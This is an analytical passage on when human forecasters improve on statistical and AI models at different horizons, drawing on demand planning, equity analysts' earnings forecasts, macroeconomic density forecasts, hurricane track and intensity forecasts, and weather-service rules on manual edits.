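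Upward changes tend to do the most damage in such months. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found this in the records of a European maker of household and personal care products. They also borrow an example in which sales are equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. A forecast of 30 has the smallest average miss, but a forecast of 22 has the lowest mean absolute percentage error, so a planner judged on percentage error would do well to forecast low.

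Whether the company's planners appeared to improve the forecasts depended on the error measure. They changed 4,779 of 6,882 one-month forecasts, covering 412 products. Among the changed forecasts, the mean absolute percentage error rose from 48% to 57%, and it still rose, from 34.5% to 37.2%, after Davydenko and Fildes removed the most extreme 2%. The median percentage error, however, fell from 25% to 20%. The median isn't a safe measure either, since it can improve while the largest and costliest errors get worse.

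Davydenko and Fildes recommend dividing the planner's mean absolute error for each product by the model's. A ratio of 0.8 means that the planner's changes cut the error by a fifth. They then take the geometric mean of the ratios across products, which multiplies the ratios together and takes the appropriate root, and give more weight to products with more forecasts. If changes halve the error for one product and double it for another, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, which means no overall change. An ordinary average would give 1.25 and make the planner look worse than the model. Measured with the weighted geometric mean, the planners' changes reduced the error by about 10%.

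That result is for a different company and only for forecasts one month ahead, so it can't be used to correct Organon's figures. But it shows that the mean absolute percentage error can rise as much as Organon's did while errors in units sold get smaller. Davydenko and Fildes also criticise Franses and Legerstee's earlier one-month analysis for relying on a root mean squared *percentage* error. But the horizon study defines its measure as the root mean squared *prediction* error, which doesn't divide by sales, so percentage distortions can't explain the losses on that measure.

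The distortion could also vary with the horizon. If planners raise forecasts more often close to the sale, percentage errors will make the near months look worse relative to the far ones.

### Other companies

Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019), in *Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, tracked more than 307,200 successive adjustments from eight business cases. As the sale approached, forecasters made more changes, and the changes became larger and more positive. At Organon, by contrast, the experts changed nearly every forecast at every horizon, and their average change grew larger the further ahead they forecast, up to month nine. The company, as well as the horizon, evidently affects when people step in.

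More frequent changes near the sale make sense if planners are responding to fresh news about orders and promotions. A steady upward shift is harder to explain that way, because if the model is unbiased, cuts made in response to news should total about as much as increases. Van den Broeke and colleagues also found that changes could reduce accuracy both close to the sale and far from it.

The clearest result in favour of the far months comes from a field experiment in online retail. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods supplier sold to one of China's largest online retailers. They compared three arrangements:

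- In *automation*, people designed and trained the system but left the forecasts to it.
- In *adjustable automation*, people intervened at the main steps.
- In *augmentation*, people took part in every step.

Human involvement helped most at long horizons when uncertainty was low. It was least likely to help, and could do harm, at short horizons when uncertainty was high.

The horizon result is easier to explain if planners spot new trends than if they hear about orders early. The uncertainty result is more surprising. When the model predicts a product badly, there is more for a person to explain, so by the formula in the previous section the slope should be higher unless the person's own estimates also become noisier. People's estimates may have become noisier because the erratic products were at least as hard for them to predict as for the software.

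The experiment can't show whether planners should override more in the far months, because taking part in every step of a forecast is different from changing a finished one. The result also depends on how well the products were matched. Revilla and colleagues matched them on turnover, price, segment and category, but the products would also need to be alike in other ways that affect forecast accuracy.

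At both ends of the supposed U, planners would have to know things the software doesn't and use them well, and the broader evidence that they do is weak. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. The paper found little sign that forecasters made effective use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Removing bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them, so at least some of the damage from the adjustments was predictable enough to correct.

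Better software may also change where planners intervene. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to an AI forecasting system. Managers made smaller changes as the algorithm improved, though they reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI. Planners can learn fairly quickly how accurate the model's forecasts for next month are, but they have to wait a year to check a twelve-month forecast, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

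A company can measure whether its changes help more in the near or the far months only if it keeps every version of a forecast. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, stores the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts, and calculates forecast value added by comparing them on the same products, forecast dates, horizons and outcomes. For sales in a given March, Organon would need the twelve model forecasts it made over the preceding year and the expert's change to each one. It could then use the actual March sales to test whether the changes made in February helped more than those made the previous March. Comparing individual planners requires more care. *Phorecaster365* notes that a company may give the difficult cases to particular people, so a planner's poor results may reflect harder products.

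## Do analysts and economists beat models only in the short run?

Equity analysts, who study companies for banks and brokers, forecast earnings more accurately than machine-learning models one year ahead, but less accurately two and three years ahead. They publish forecasts of each company's earnings per share (its annual profit divided by the number of shares), and companies later report the actual figures, so researchers can compare analysts with models over tens of thousands of forecasts. Planners start from a model's forecast and adjust it, but most analysts don't. An investor who uses an analyst's forecast in place of a model's is still making a full override, so the algebra of the adjustment slope applies in the same way.

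### Analysts against machine learning

De Silva and Thesmar collected forecasts for non-financial US companies that reported earnings between 1990 and 2020. For each company and year, they took the median of the forecasts analysts issued in the 45 days after the annual results. The models made their forecasts at the same point, using stock-market data and three years of company accounts. De Silva and Thesmar trained each model on a moving five-year window to keep later results out of the training data. Of the seven machine-learning methods they tried, the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate at every horizon.

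The table shows mean squared errors as a percentage of average squared earnings per share. The "No change" forecast repeats the latest annual figure. The last column shows the errors of a random forest that also used the analysts' forecast as an input.

| Years ahead | Analysts | No change | Random forest | Random forest with analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
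| 2 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| 3 | 42.4 | 35.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 |

The analysts beat every model one year ahead. Two years ahead they lost to every model, including the "no change" rule, and three years ahead their squared error was about 70% higher than the random forest's. Comparing forecasters within a row of the table is safer than comparing results between rows, because the three-year sample is different. Few analysts publish three-year forecasts, and those who do mostly cover larger, older and more profitable companies, so the third row has only about a quarter as many observations as the others. This difference in the sample probably explains why the random forest seems to do better at three years than at two.

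De Silva and Thesmar report that combining analysts' forecasts with those of a random forest model cuts the analysts' squared error by about 10% one year ahead and about 33% further out. Most of the long-range gain comes from the model. Adding the analysts' forecasts to the model's cut the model's squared error by 36% at one year, 8% at two and 3% at three. An investor with a good model would therefore lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring analysts' forecasts for next year, though the loss would be very small by the third year.

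### Why the analysts fall behind

The analysts could be losing because they know less about distant years, or because they make worse use of what they know. De Silva and Thesmar separated these explanations by estimating the information advantage, squared bias and noise at each horizon. The figures below are averages over the seven machine-learning methods, from the 2021 version of the paper. They are percentages of average squared earnings, with earnings divided by the share price, so their units differ from those in the first table. The last three columns follow from the formulas for the adjustment slope.

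| Years ahead | Information advantage | Squared bias | Noise | Slope | Change in squared error, analysts' forecast | Change in squared error, 50-50 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.68 | 2.39 | 1.58 | 0.59 | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.36 | 5.19 | 0.22 | +11.9 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 12.59 | 8.65 | 0.21 | +15.6 | +1.1 |

The information advantage hardly changes, but at three years the bias is more than twice as large as that advantage and the noise is about 1.5 times as large as it. The slope varies somewhat with the choice of machine-learning method, but the conclusion is the same for all seven methods, with a slope above 1/2 at one year and below 1/3 at three.

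At Organon, averaging the expert's forecast with the model's reduced the typical error at all twelve horizons. Here the same rule helps at one year but does slight harm at two and three, because the best weight for the analysts' forecasts is only about a fifth. An even split works well when the slope is near 1/2, but it may not stay there when the horizon is measured in years.

In the 2024 version, de Silva and Thesmar find that the information advantage decays rapidly, though bias and noise still increase strongly with the horizon. One possible reason for the change is how the 2021 version estimated the advantage. The method calculates the covariance between the part of the analysts' forecast that public data can't explain and the part of actual earnings that public data can't explain. If analysts use their private information *z* correctly, this covariance equals the variance of *z*, which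 is the information advantage. If they react *α* times as strongly as they should, the covariance is *α* times the variance of *z*, and the estimate is too high by the same factor. Analysts who reacted twice as strongly as they should to information worth 2.8 would appear to have an advantage of 5.6.

An appendix to the 2021 version estimates *α* at about 1 at short horizons and above 1 at long ones. With this correction, the information advantage declines slightly as the horizon lengthens. This is in the same direction as the 2024 result, but the decline in that result was rapid. The correction also assumes that the number of analysts following a company is unrelated to the analysts' private information, and de Silva and Thesmar were not confident about that assumption.

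Both versions imply the same winner at each horizon, but they differ on whether the analysts' three-year forecasts are worth improving. If the analysts' advantage is the same at every horizon, an analyst who removed all bias and noise would beat the model by as much at three years as at one. If most of the advantage is gone by three years, removing bias and noise would make the analyst's forecasts little better than the model's.

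De Silva and Thesmar attribute the growing bias and noise to analysts' reliance on a rough first guess, the "cognitive default" described earlier. Fitting a model of this to the data, they estimate that analysts give the default a weight of 5% at one year, 15% at two and 22% at three. As the model predicts, analysts also disagree more about distant years.

The noise was also larger for companies with more volatile share prices. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why people in the Chinese retail experiment helped least with unpredictable products. Their own estimates may get worse along with the model's.

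Averaging forecasts from more analysts reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. De Silva and Thesmar estimate that going from one analyst to an unlimited number would cut the noise from 1.8 to 0.4 in one-year forecasts, and from 6.5 to 3.2 in three-year forecasts. Analysts share the noise that remains, perhaps because they read one another's reports. Averaging also can't remove a bias they have in common.

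### How much of the short-run lead is the calendar?

Comparing analysts with a much simpler forecast can show where their near-term lead comes from. In *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings*, Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2010) compared analysts with a random walk (the "no change" rule). They measured the difference between the two absolute errors, as a fraction of the company's share price, in each of the 36 months before an earnings announcement. The one-year comparison covered 10,919 companies.

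In the month of the earnings announcement, the analysts' forecasts were closer than the random walk's by $2.82 per $100 of share price. Eleven months before the announcement, they were closer by only 35 cents. For earnings two years ahead, the analysts' lead shrank to 3 cents at 21 months, and by 23 months the random walk was closer by 14 cents. At 35 months, the random walk was closer by 41 cents.

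The analysts' lead did not shrink steadily, though. At 24 months they were ahead again, by 66 cents, which is more than their lead at 11 months. This was because the random walk had older data, not because the analysts forecast better. At 23 months, the random walk uses an annual figure that the company has just announced. At 24 months that figure isn't out yet, so the random walk uses the previous year's, while the analysts have already seen most of the results that go into the new figure.

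Bradshaw and colleagues then based the random walk on the latest four quarters instead of the latest full year. The analysts' largest lead fell from $2.82 to 62 cents, and in the third year the random walk was at least as accurate as the analysts at almost every horizon. So most of the analysts' largest lead came from knowing about quarters that had already ended. A model updated every quarter can use the same information.

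The evidence that the random walk beats analysts at long range is weaker than it looks. Few analysts publish a forecast for the third year, so Bradshaw and colleagues constructed most of these forecasts by extending the two-year forecast at the analysts' long-term growth rate. Where analysts had published an explicit three-year forecast, they beat the random walk throughout, by 54 cents at 24 months and 20 cents at 35. De Silva and Thesmar also used explicit forecasts, but in their data the "no change" rule had a squared error 17% below the analysts' at three years. Both results can be right, because absolute and squared errors can rank two forecasts differently, as they did in the planner's file.

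Results also vary widely around the average for all companies. At 35 months, the random walk's lead was only 12 cents for companies that analysts had followed for at least five years, but $1.16 for those in their first year of coverage. For companies with below-median sales, the random walk led by almost $1.50 at 23 months. Early comparisons used mostly large, mature companies, which is one reason accounting researchers came to believe that analysts were better in general.

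The two forecasts also tend to miss in opposite directions. The random walk is usually too low because it leaves out earnings growth, which is about 50 cents a year per $100 of share price. Analysts' forecasts are usually too high, and much more so at long horizons. The typical biases are similar in size, so averaging the two forecasts should cancel much of both.

Bradshaw and colleagues' published version (2012) added a third forecast, a naive extrapolation of the analysts' one-year forecasts. The extrapolation was the most accurate of the three at two and three years. The analysts' one-year forecasts evidently contained useful information about the later years, but whatever the analysts added in their direct forecasts of those years reduced accuracy. An investor could therefore extrapolate from the analysts' forecast for next year and ignore their forecasts for the years after it.

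The evidence conflicts on which long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2010 draft, analysts did far better when they predicted a fall in earnings. Eleven months ahead, their lead was $2.09 for predicted falls and less than a cent for predicted rises. That would make sense if analysts are reluctant to be pessimistic without a good reason. But *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) says the published version found that the random walk was more accurate when analysts' forecasts were negative. The draft's result is therefore a poor basis for a rule about pessimistic overrides.

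Analysts don't always beat models in the short run, either. *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* also describes work by Ball and Ghysels (2018), who added frequent market information, such as share returns, volatility and oil prices, to quarterly accounting data. Their model was more accurate than the analysts, and combining the two sets of forecasts also beat the analysts alone. De Silva and Thesmar's models used yearly data and were less accurate than analysts one year ahead. How long analysts keep their lead seems to depend partly on how recent the model's data are.

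### When near-term information gets cheaper

Analysts also choose how much effort to put into each horizon. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Fresard, 2024) studies the effect of new data that mainly concern the near future. Alternative data come from sources outside company accounts, such as satellite images or social-media posts. A count of cars outside a chain's shops helps predict this quarter's sales but is almost no help in predicting profits in three years.

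Dessaint and colleagues show theoretically that such data can improve short-term forecasts but make long-term ones worse. When short-term information is easier to get, analysts have reason to spend more time on the short term, which leaves less for the long term. The researchers tested this prediction on equity analysts' forecasts and confirmed it.

Analysts can therefore fall behind at long horizons without making any mistake in reasoning, and the usual division of labour is less stable than it looks. If analysts' knowledge of the near future comes increasingly from data that anyone can buy, an investment firm can give the same data to its model. The analysts, having neglected the later years, might then lose part of their lead in the near ones too. A firm that wants human judgment about year three may have to pay some of its analysts to work on nothing else.

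### Forecasts of the economy

Economists who forecast growth or inflation have a harder job than analysts in one respect. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a company's managers can guide analysts towards a figure and then use their accounting discretion to report a number close to it. Nobody can do the same with gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. The paper cites earlier studies in which statistical models predicted interest rates, recessions and GDP more accurately than experts.

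*Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) examines forecasts of UK output growth and inflation. A density forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome instead of a single number. Galvão and colleagues define judgment as the difference between professional forecasters' density and a statistical model's. Forecasters may disagree with the model about the central figure, how uncertain it is, or whether the risks lie mostly on one side, so an overall comparison would mix good judgments with bad ones.

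To test each part separately, they used entropic tilting, which changes the model's density as little as possible while making it match the forecasters on one chosen feature. To match their mean, the method multiplies the density at each outcome *y* by exp(*γy*), with *γ* chosen to give the right mean, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, if the model's forecast for growth is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasters expect 1.5%, the tilted density is centred on 1.5% and still has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of negative growth rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the forecasters instead accept the 2% but think the standard deviation should be 1.5, that chance rises to 9.1%.

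Judgments about the central figure tended to improve the forecasts at short horizons and when the economy was unusually uncertain. This resembles the earnings results, and timing may again be part of the reason. Official growth figures come out after the quarter ends, and until then an economist can look at surveys, tax receipts and news that a simple model doesn't use.

Such knowledge helps further ahead when growth is more persistent. Suppose that half of each quarter's departure from average growth carries over to the next quarter, when a new shock with a variance of 1 is added. The model uses growth data through last quarter, while an economist also knows this quarter's growth. For this quarter, the economist has no error and the model's mean squared error is 1. For next quarter, the economist's mean squared error is 1 and the model's is 1.25, so the economist's is 20% lower. For the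 quarter after that, the errors are 1.25 and 1.31, and the economist's is only 5% lower.

Those figures assume an economist with no bias or noise. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* estimates that noise makes up 10–30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, and bias a similar share. Even if each is only 10%, the economist's error for next quarter rises from 1 to 1.25, which is no better than the model's. For the quarter after that it rises to 1.56 and the model is more accurate, so in this example the economist's perfect knowledge of the current quarter gives them a lead only for that quarter.

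An organisation can check how much of its economists' lead over the model comes from their estimate of the current quarter. It starts the model from that estimate, runs it forward, and compares the two sets of forecasts again. Any remaining lead must come from something else, such as knowing about a tax change that takes effect next year. If little remains, the economists should estimate the current quarter and leave the later quarters to the model.

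Noise seems to increase with the horizon for economists as well. Patton and Timmermann found that professional forecasters of GDP and inflation disagree more at long horizons than at short ones. De Silva and Thesmar used this work as the starting point for their own model.

The results for uncertainty are different. Galvão and colleagues found that forecasters' judgments about the variance made density forecasts worse at short horizons but could improve forecasts of extreme outcomes at longer ones. The logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecast gives more density to the actual outcome, shows how much a wrong spread can matter. For a normal forecast, an error of one standard deviation in the central figure lowers the score by 0.5 on average. With the central figure correct, doubling the correct standard deviation lowers it by 0.32, and halving it lowers it by 0.81. A forecaster who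 improves the central figure but is much too sure of it can therefore produce a worse density forecast than the model.

Human judgment about extreme outcomes may help at longer horizons, because a model's estimate of how much the economy varies comes from its sample. If the sample contains no banking crisis, the model will underestimate the probability of one, and people who remember a crisis can correct the forecast. This matters less for next quarter, since a crisis that close would usually be visible already.

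Judgments about skew, meaning whether the risks are larger on one side, generally made the forecasts worse. The exception was long-horizon forecasts of output growth after the recession of 2008–09. Because their data included the recession, the statistical models continued to predict a high risk of large falls after that risk had receded. The forecasters saw the change sooner, but their advantage would have shrunk as the models were updated with more data from the recovery. Overall, Galvão and colleagues concluded that the statistical models' densities were hard to beat.

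## What do weather and hurricane forecasters add at each lead time?

Hurricane forecasters learn within five days whether they were right, and they issue a new forecast for each storm every six hours, so they accumulate outcomes much faster than a sales planner does. In 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted storms' positions more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center did at most lead times. The model's advantage was largest at one to three days in the Atlantic and at four and five days in the eastern Pacific.

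### How forecasters make a hurricane forecast

Unlike the experts at Organon, who started from one model forecast, a hurricane forecaster compares a dozen or so models every six hours. The forecaster then issues a track (the storm's predicted positions) and maximum wind speeds for eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. The models, described in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), include physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and statistical models, which rely on how past storms behaved. A consensus combines several models, either as a plain average or with corrections for each model's past errors.

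DeepMind developed its hurricane model in partnership with the center. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that AI weather models start from current conditions, as physics-based models do, but predict what follows from patterns in decades of past weather. They run quickly, so they can produce many forecasts of the same storm. The DeepMind figures below are for the average of the model's forecasts.

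The official forecast for conditions at 12:00 Universal Time goes out at 15:00, but the main American physics-based model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run and shift it to start from the storm's actual position at 12:00. If the 06:00 run put the storm 10 nautical miles too far west at 12:00 (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), the rest of the track moves about 10 nautical miles east. The center compares its own forecasts with these shifted runs because they are the versions forecasters had when they wrote the official forecast.

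The gap between the official forecast and the best model is only a rough measure of what people added, because the official forecast draws on the model. The center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from a Miami television station, reports that DeepMind's model made forecasters more confident in issuing unusually aggressive forecasts for Hurricane Melissa. Suppose forecasters working alone would put a storm 100 miles too far east, the model puts it 40 miles too far east, and they settle on 70. Their forecast is 30 miles worse than the model's but 30 miles better than it would have been without the model. Someone who sees only the 40 and the 70 can't tell how good the forecasters' own judgment was.

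It is also easier to identify the best model after the season than before it. Nobody knew at the start of 2025 that DeepMind's would rank first, and the top rank among a dozen models is probably due in part to luck. A plain average of models is a fairer benchmark, since the center could issue one automatically. In the Atlantic in 2025, official track errors were 11–18% smaller than those of such an average at every lead time. Over 2023–25, the official forecasts and the average were about equally good. The forecasters' larger lead in 2025 may therefore come partly from having DeepMind's model to consult.

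### Track errors in 2025

The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between storms' predicted and actual positions. Within each basin, both sets of forecasts cover the same forecast times.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Atlantic, number of forecasts | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
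| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues call this "slightly" better, which seems too modest. By 120 hours, the forecasters were ahead by 3%. In the eastern Pacific, the two were level for the first day, but the model's errors were 14% smaller at 72 hours and 22% smaller at 120. Someone deciding whether to leave the fifth day to people or to the model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which basin they looked at.

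Neither conclusion is safe, because so few storms last long enough to test a five-day forecast. A storm that lasts ten days supplies about 20 five-day forecasts, which overlap heavily, and three such storms would account for all 59 in the Atlantic. The official five-day positions there were on average 120 miles too far to the east-northeast, compared with an average of 11 miles in roughly that direction over the previous five years. This is probably because a few storms all ended up west-southwest of their forecast positions, since the forecasters are unlikely to have acquired such a large bias in one season.

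With the two basins pooled, the model's advantage was 8% at 24 hours, 17% at 72 hours and 6% at 120 hours. Hogsett, who was the center's science officer, said in the Q&A that the official forecast beats any individual model over many storms. In 2025, the official track forecast did not beat DeepMind's model.

### The 2026 season

The 2026 season was a better test because DeepMind's model had already come first once, so it wasn't being picked in hindsight. By 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Those figures, from the former center branch chief James Franklin, pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The model and the forecasters were about equally accurate on intensity, meaning a storm's maximum wind speed,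 and a corrected consensus was more accurate than either.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model was still ahead in track forecasting in mid-October. Franklin's figures are preliminary. The center published its full 2025 results at the end of March 2026, so its full 2026 results will probably appear in spring 2027.

The 30% probably comes mostly from Pacific storms. The Atlantic had only ten named storms all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and its first hurricane formed in October. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's advantage at long lead times was already in the Pacific in 2025, so the 30% doesn't settle who forecasts better five days ahead in the Atlantic.

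The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Physics-based models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Lowry reports that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the physics-based ensembles were a day or more late. But the center's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the official forecast was better than DeepMind's model at predicting how strong Isaias would become.

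### Forecasting a storm's strength

Forecasters also did best against the models on intensity in 2025. In the eastern Pacific, the errors in their official wind-speed forecasts were 7% to 21% smaller than the DeepMind model's at all eight lead times. In the Atlantic, their errors were 14% smaller at 12 hours and 7% smaller at 120, but the model was slightly better from 36 to 60 hours. A physics-based hurricane model beat both at five days in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 12.0 knots (nautical miles per hour), compared with 14.2 for the forecasters and 16.7 for DeepMind's model.

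The hardest cases involve *rapid intensification*, in which a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score forecasts of it using the critical success index, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of cases in which rapid intensification was predicted, happened, or both. If it happens ten times and a forecaster predicts it eight times, five of them correctly, the index is 5/13, or 0.38. In both basins, over 2023–25, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models and detected more cases.

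This is good evidence that the forecasters beat the older models, but not that they beat DeepMind's, which was available in only the last of the three seasons. The comparison is also limited to storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so false alarms about other storms don't count against the forecasters. In the eastern Pacific, when rapid intensification was happening or forecast, the official forecasts' wind-speed errors were among the smallest for the first 36 hours, but some models did better at longer lead times, on small samples.

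One possible reason for the forecasters' success is that averaging many model runs hides extremes. If a storm's winds rise by 40 knots in 20 of 50 runs and don't change in the other 30, the average rise is 16 knots, well short of rapid intensification. If the runs reflect the true odds, a forecast of 16 minimizes the expected squared error but gives no warning of rapid intensification. A forecaster who predicts 40 will usually be wrong but will detect more of these events. So forecasters may detect more of them partly because they are trying to catch rapid intensification rather than minimize squared error.

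The forecasters' strongest case was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 160 knots. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, reports that five days earlier, when Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots, the National Hurricane Center predicted winds of 125 knots. At lead times through 96 hours, the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model. DeepMind's model predicted the storm's track as well as the forecasters did, or slightly better. The forecasters deserve credit for predicting such a large increase in intensity, but they had also consulted DeepMind's model.

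A model that predicts a hurricane's track well may still predict its intensity poorly. WPLG Local 10 reports that an AI model from the European weather centre predicted track about as well as DeepMind's model in 2025, but predicted intensity worse than a simple rule based on past storms. A forecaster looking three days ahead would have been right to accept the model's position for a storm but override its wind speed. In August 2026, the model's developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

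### Why forecasters hold back from the latest run

Forecasters sometimes depart from a model because it keeps changing. A model may move a storm's predicted landfall east in one run and back west six hours later, while people must decide whether to evacuate. WPLG Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Over 2023–25, its four- and five-day track forecasts changed less between updates than those of five leading models and consensus forecasts. One of these, a plain average of models, was about as accurate as the center's forecast. DeepMind's model wasn't in that comparison.

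Whether steadiness reduces accuracy depends on how much of each shift in the model's track is real. Suppose the latest run is 60 miles east of the last official forecast, and the forecaster moves only 30 miles. If the whole shift is real, this caution adds 30 miles of error. If only half of it is real, moving 30 miles is exactly right. By the adjustment slope described earlier, the forecaster's 30-mile adjustment back to the west improves accuracy if less than three quarters of the typical shift is real.

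If a model used its data perfectly, its successive forecasts wouldn't zigzag in a predictable way. If we could tell that tonight's eastward shift in the storm's forecast track would partly reverse tomorrow, the model should have shifted the track less tonight. When runs do tend to reverse, averaging the last few makes the forecast steadier and more accurate. A short program could do that, so a jumpy model isn't by itself a reason to involve a person. People are more useful for judging whether a particular shift is real, for example when an aircraft has just measured the winds steering the storm.

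Forecasters value steadiness because a model can have a smaller average error over a storm's life and still be harder to use for the most important decision. Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, is an example. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the whole storm. But its predictions of where Lowell would be at its closest approach to Hawaii jumped around before settling on a track further east, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the right track sooner.

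Holding back from changing a forecast may be worthwhile even when it makes the forecast less accurate. If a county starts an evacuation, cancels it and starts again, residents lose time and may trust the next order less. Average track error doesn't account for these effects.

### Rain and temperature

People who forecast everyday weather were competing with strong automated forecasts well before AI weather models arrived. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues studied a US government center that forecasts for the whole country. They scored its rain forecasts with the critical success index, applied to areas of heavy rain rather than to intensifying storms. For an inch or more of rain in a day, the forecasters' scores one day ahead were 20–40% higher than those of two American models and 5–15% higher than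 those of the European model.

The forecasters beat the main American model by about as much three days ahead as one day ahead. But for extreme rain (at least three inches in a day), they did much better than some of the models one day ahead, while three days ahead their scores were not clearly different from those of any leading model.

From 2007 to 2012, the forecasters' errors for daily maximum temperatures three to seven days ahead were 4–5% smaller than those of the American model with a statistical correction, even though this automated forecast came out four hours later than theirs. When they changed the automated forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%, compared with about 5% for small changes. However, the forecasters could also see the European model, which the automated forecast didn't use, so some of their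 advantage probably came from access to another model rather than from good judgment.

The forecasters' advantage disappeared against better automated forecasts. In 2012, a bias-corrected automatic blend of many models predicted rain about as well as they did, one and three days ahead and for both amounts of rain. The blend was ready about an hour before their forecasts. For temperature, the corrected average of the European model's many runs beat the forecasters on days five to seven. They received that model's output nine hours before issuing their final forecast, so they would have done better on those days by using the corrected average unchanged.

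To correct temperature forecasts, a program keeps a running estimate of each model's bias at each place. At each update, the new estimate is 98% of the old one plus 2% of the latest error, and the program subtracts it from the model's next forecast. This works well for lasting biases but adjusts slowly. If a model suddenly becomes 3 degrees too warm, the program needs 34 updates to correct half of the error. A forecaster who notices the change on the second day and knows why it happened can improve the forecast for weeks. Novak and colleagues report that their forecasters had begun to make manual corrections for biases that come and go with the weather pattern.

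### Limits on changing the later days

*Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) describes how the American and Australian weather services came to limit the changes forecasters make by hand to the later days of the forecast. In the United States, 122 local offices edited their own forecast maps, and the maps often didn't match at the boundaries. In 2008 the service's Central Region, which has 38 offices, set up a team of managers and union members, which found that many offices were ignoring the existing policy for days four to seven. The region later adopted a common process for those days and wanted forecasters to concentrate on the near term.

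The American team was concerned mainly with consistency between offices, but also with accuracy. Its plan to blend models for days four to seven drew on work by Mass and Baars. Their related conference paper, *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (2005), noted that averages of statistically corrected models had done well against people in forecasting contests.

Australia's rule is national and covers more days. Forecasters in New South Wales began using an automated first draft for days five to seven in 2012, and by mid-2019 the standard procedure across the country was to start from an automated draft for days three to seven. Forecasters may change the draft only where it has a known weakness and the weather would seriously affect the community, and they record when and why.

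Before adopting the national rule, the Australian service compared the automated drafts with its official forecasts and found them broadly comparable in quality. In many cases, forecasts from the blend were also steadier than the official ones, although many forecasters had worried that a forecast built from fresh model output each time would flip back and forth. At the hurricane center, the official forecast was steadier, even compared with a plain average of models. Human forecasts are therefore not always the steadier ones, and a service has to measure this for its own forecasts.

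Forecasters also objected that blending smooths out extreme weather. Just and Foley reply that the blend will show a severe event if the models agree on it, which is true, but the objection is mostly about cases in which they disagree. Suppose five models each predict 50 millimetres of rain, but in five different districts. The blend gives 10 millimetres in each district, so no district prepares for a flood, although all five models predict one somewhere. Australia's exception lets a forecaster step in here, which a strict ban on changing the forecast for the later days would prevent.

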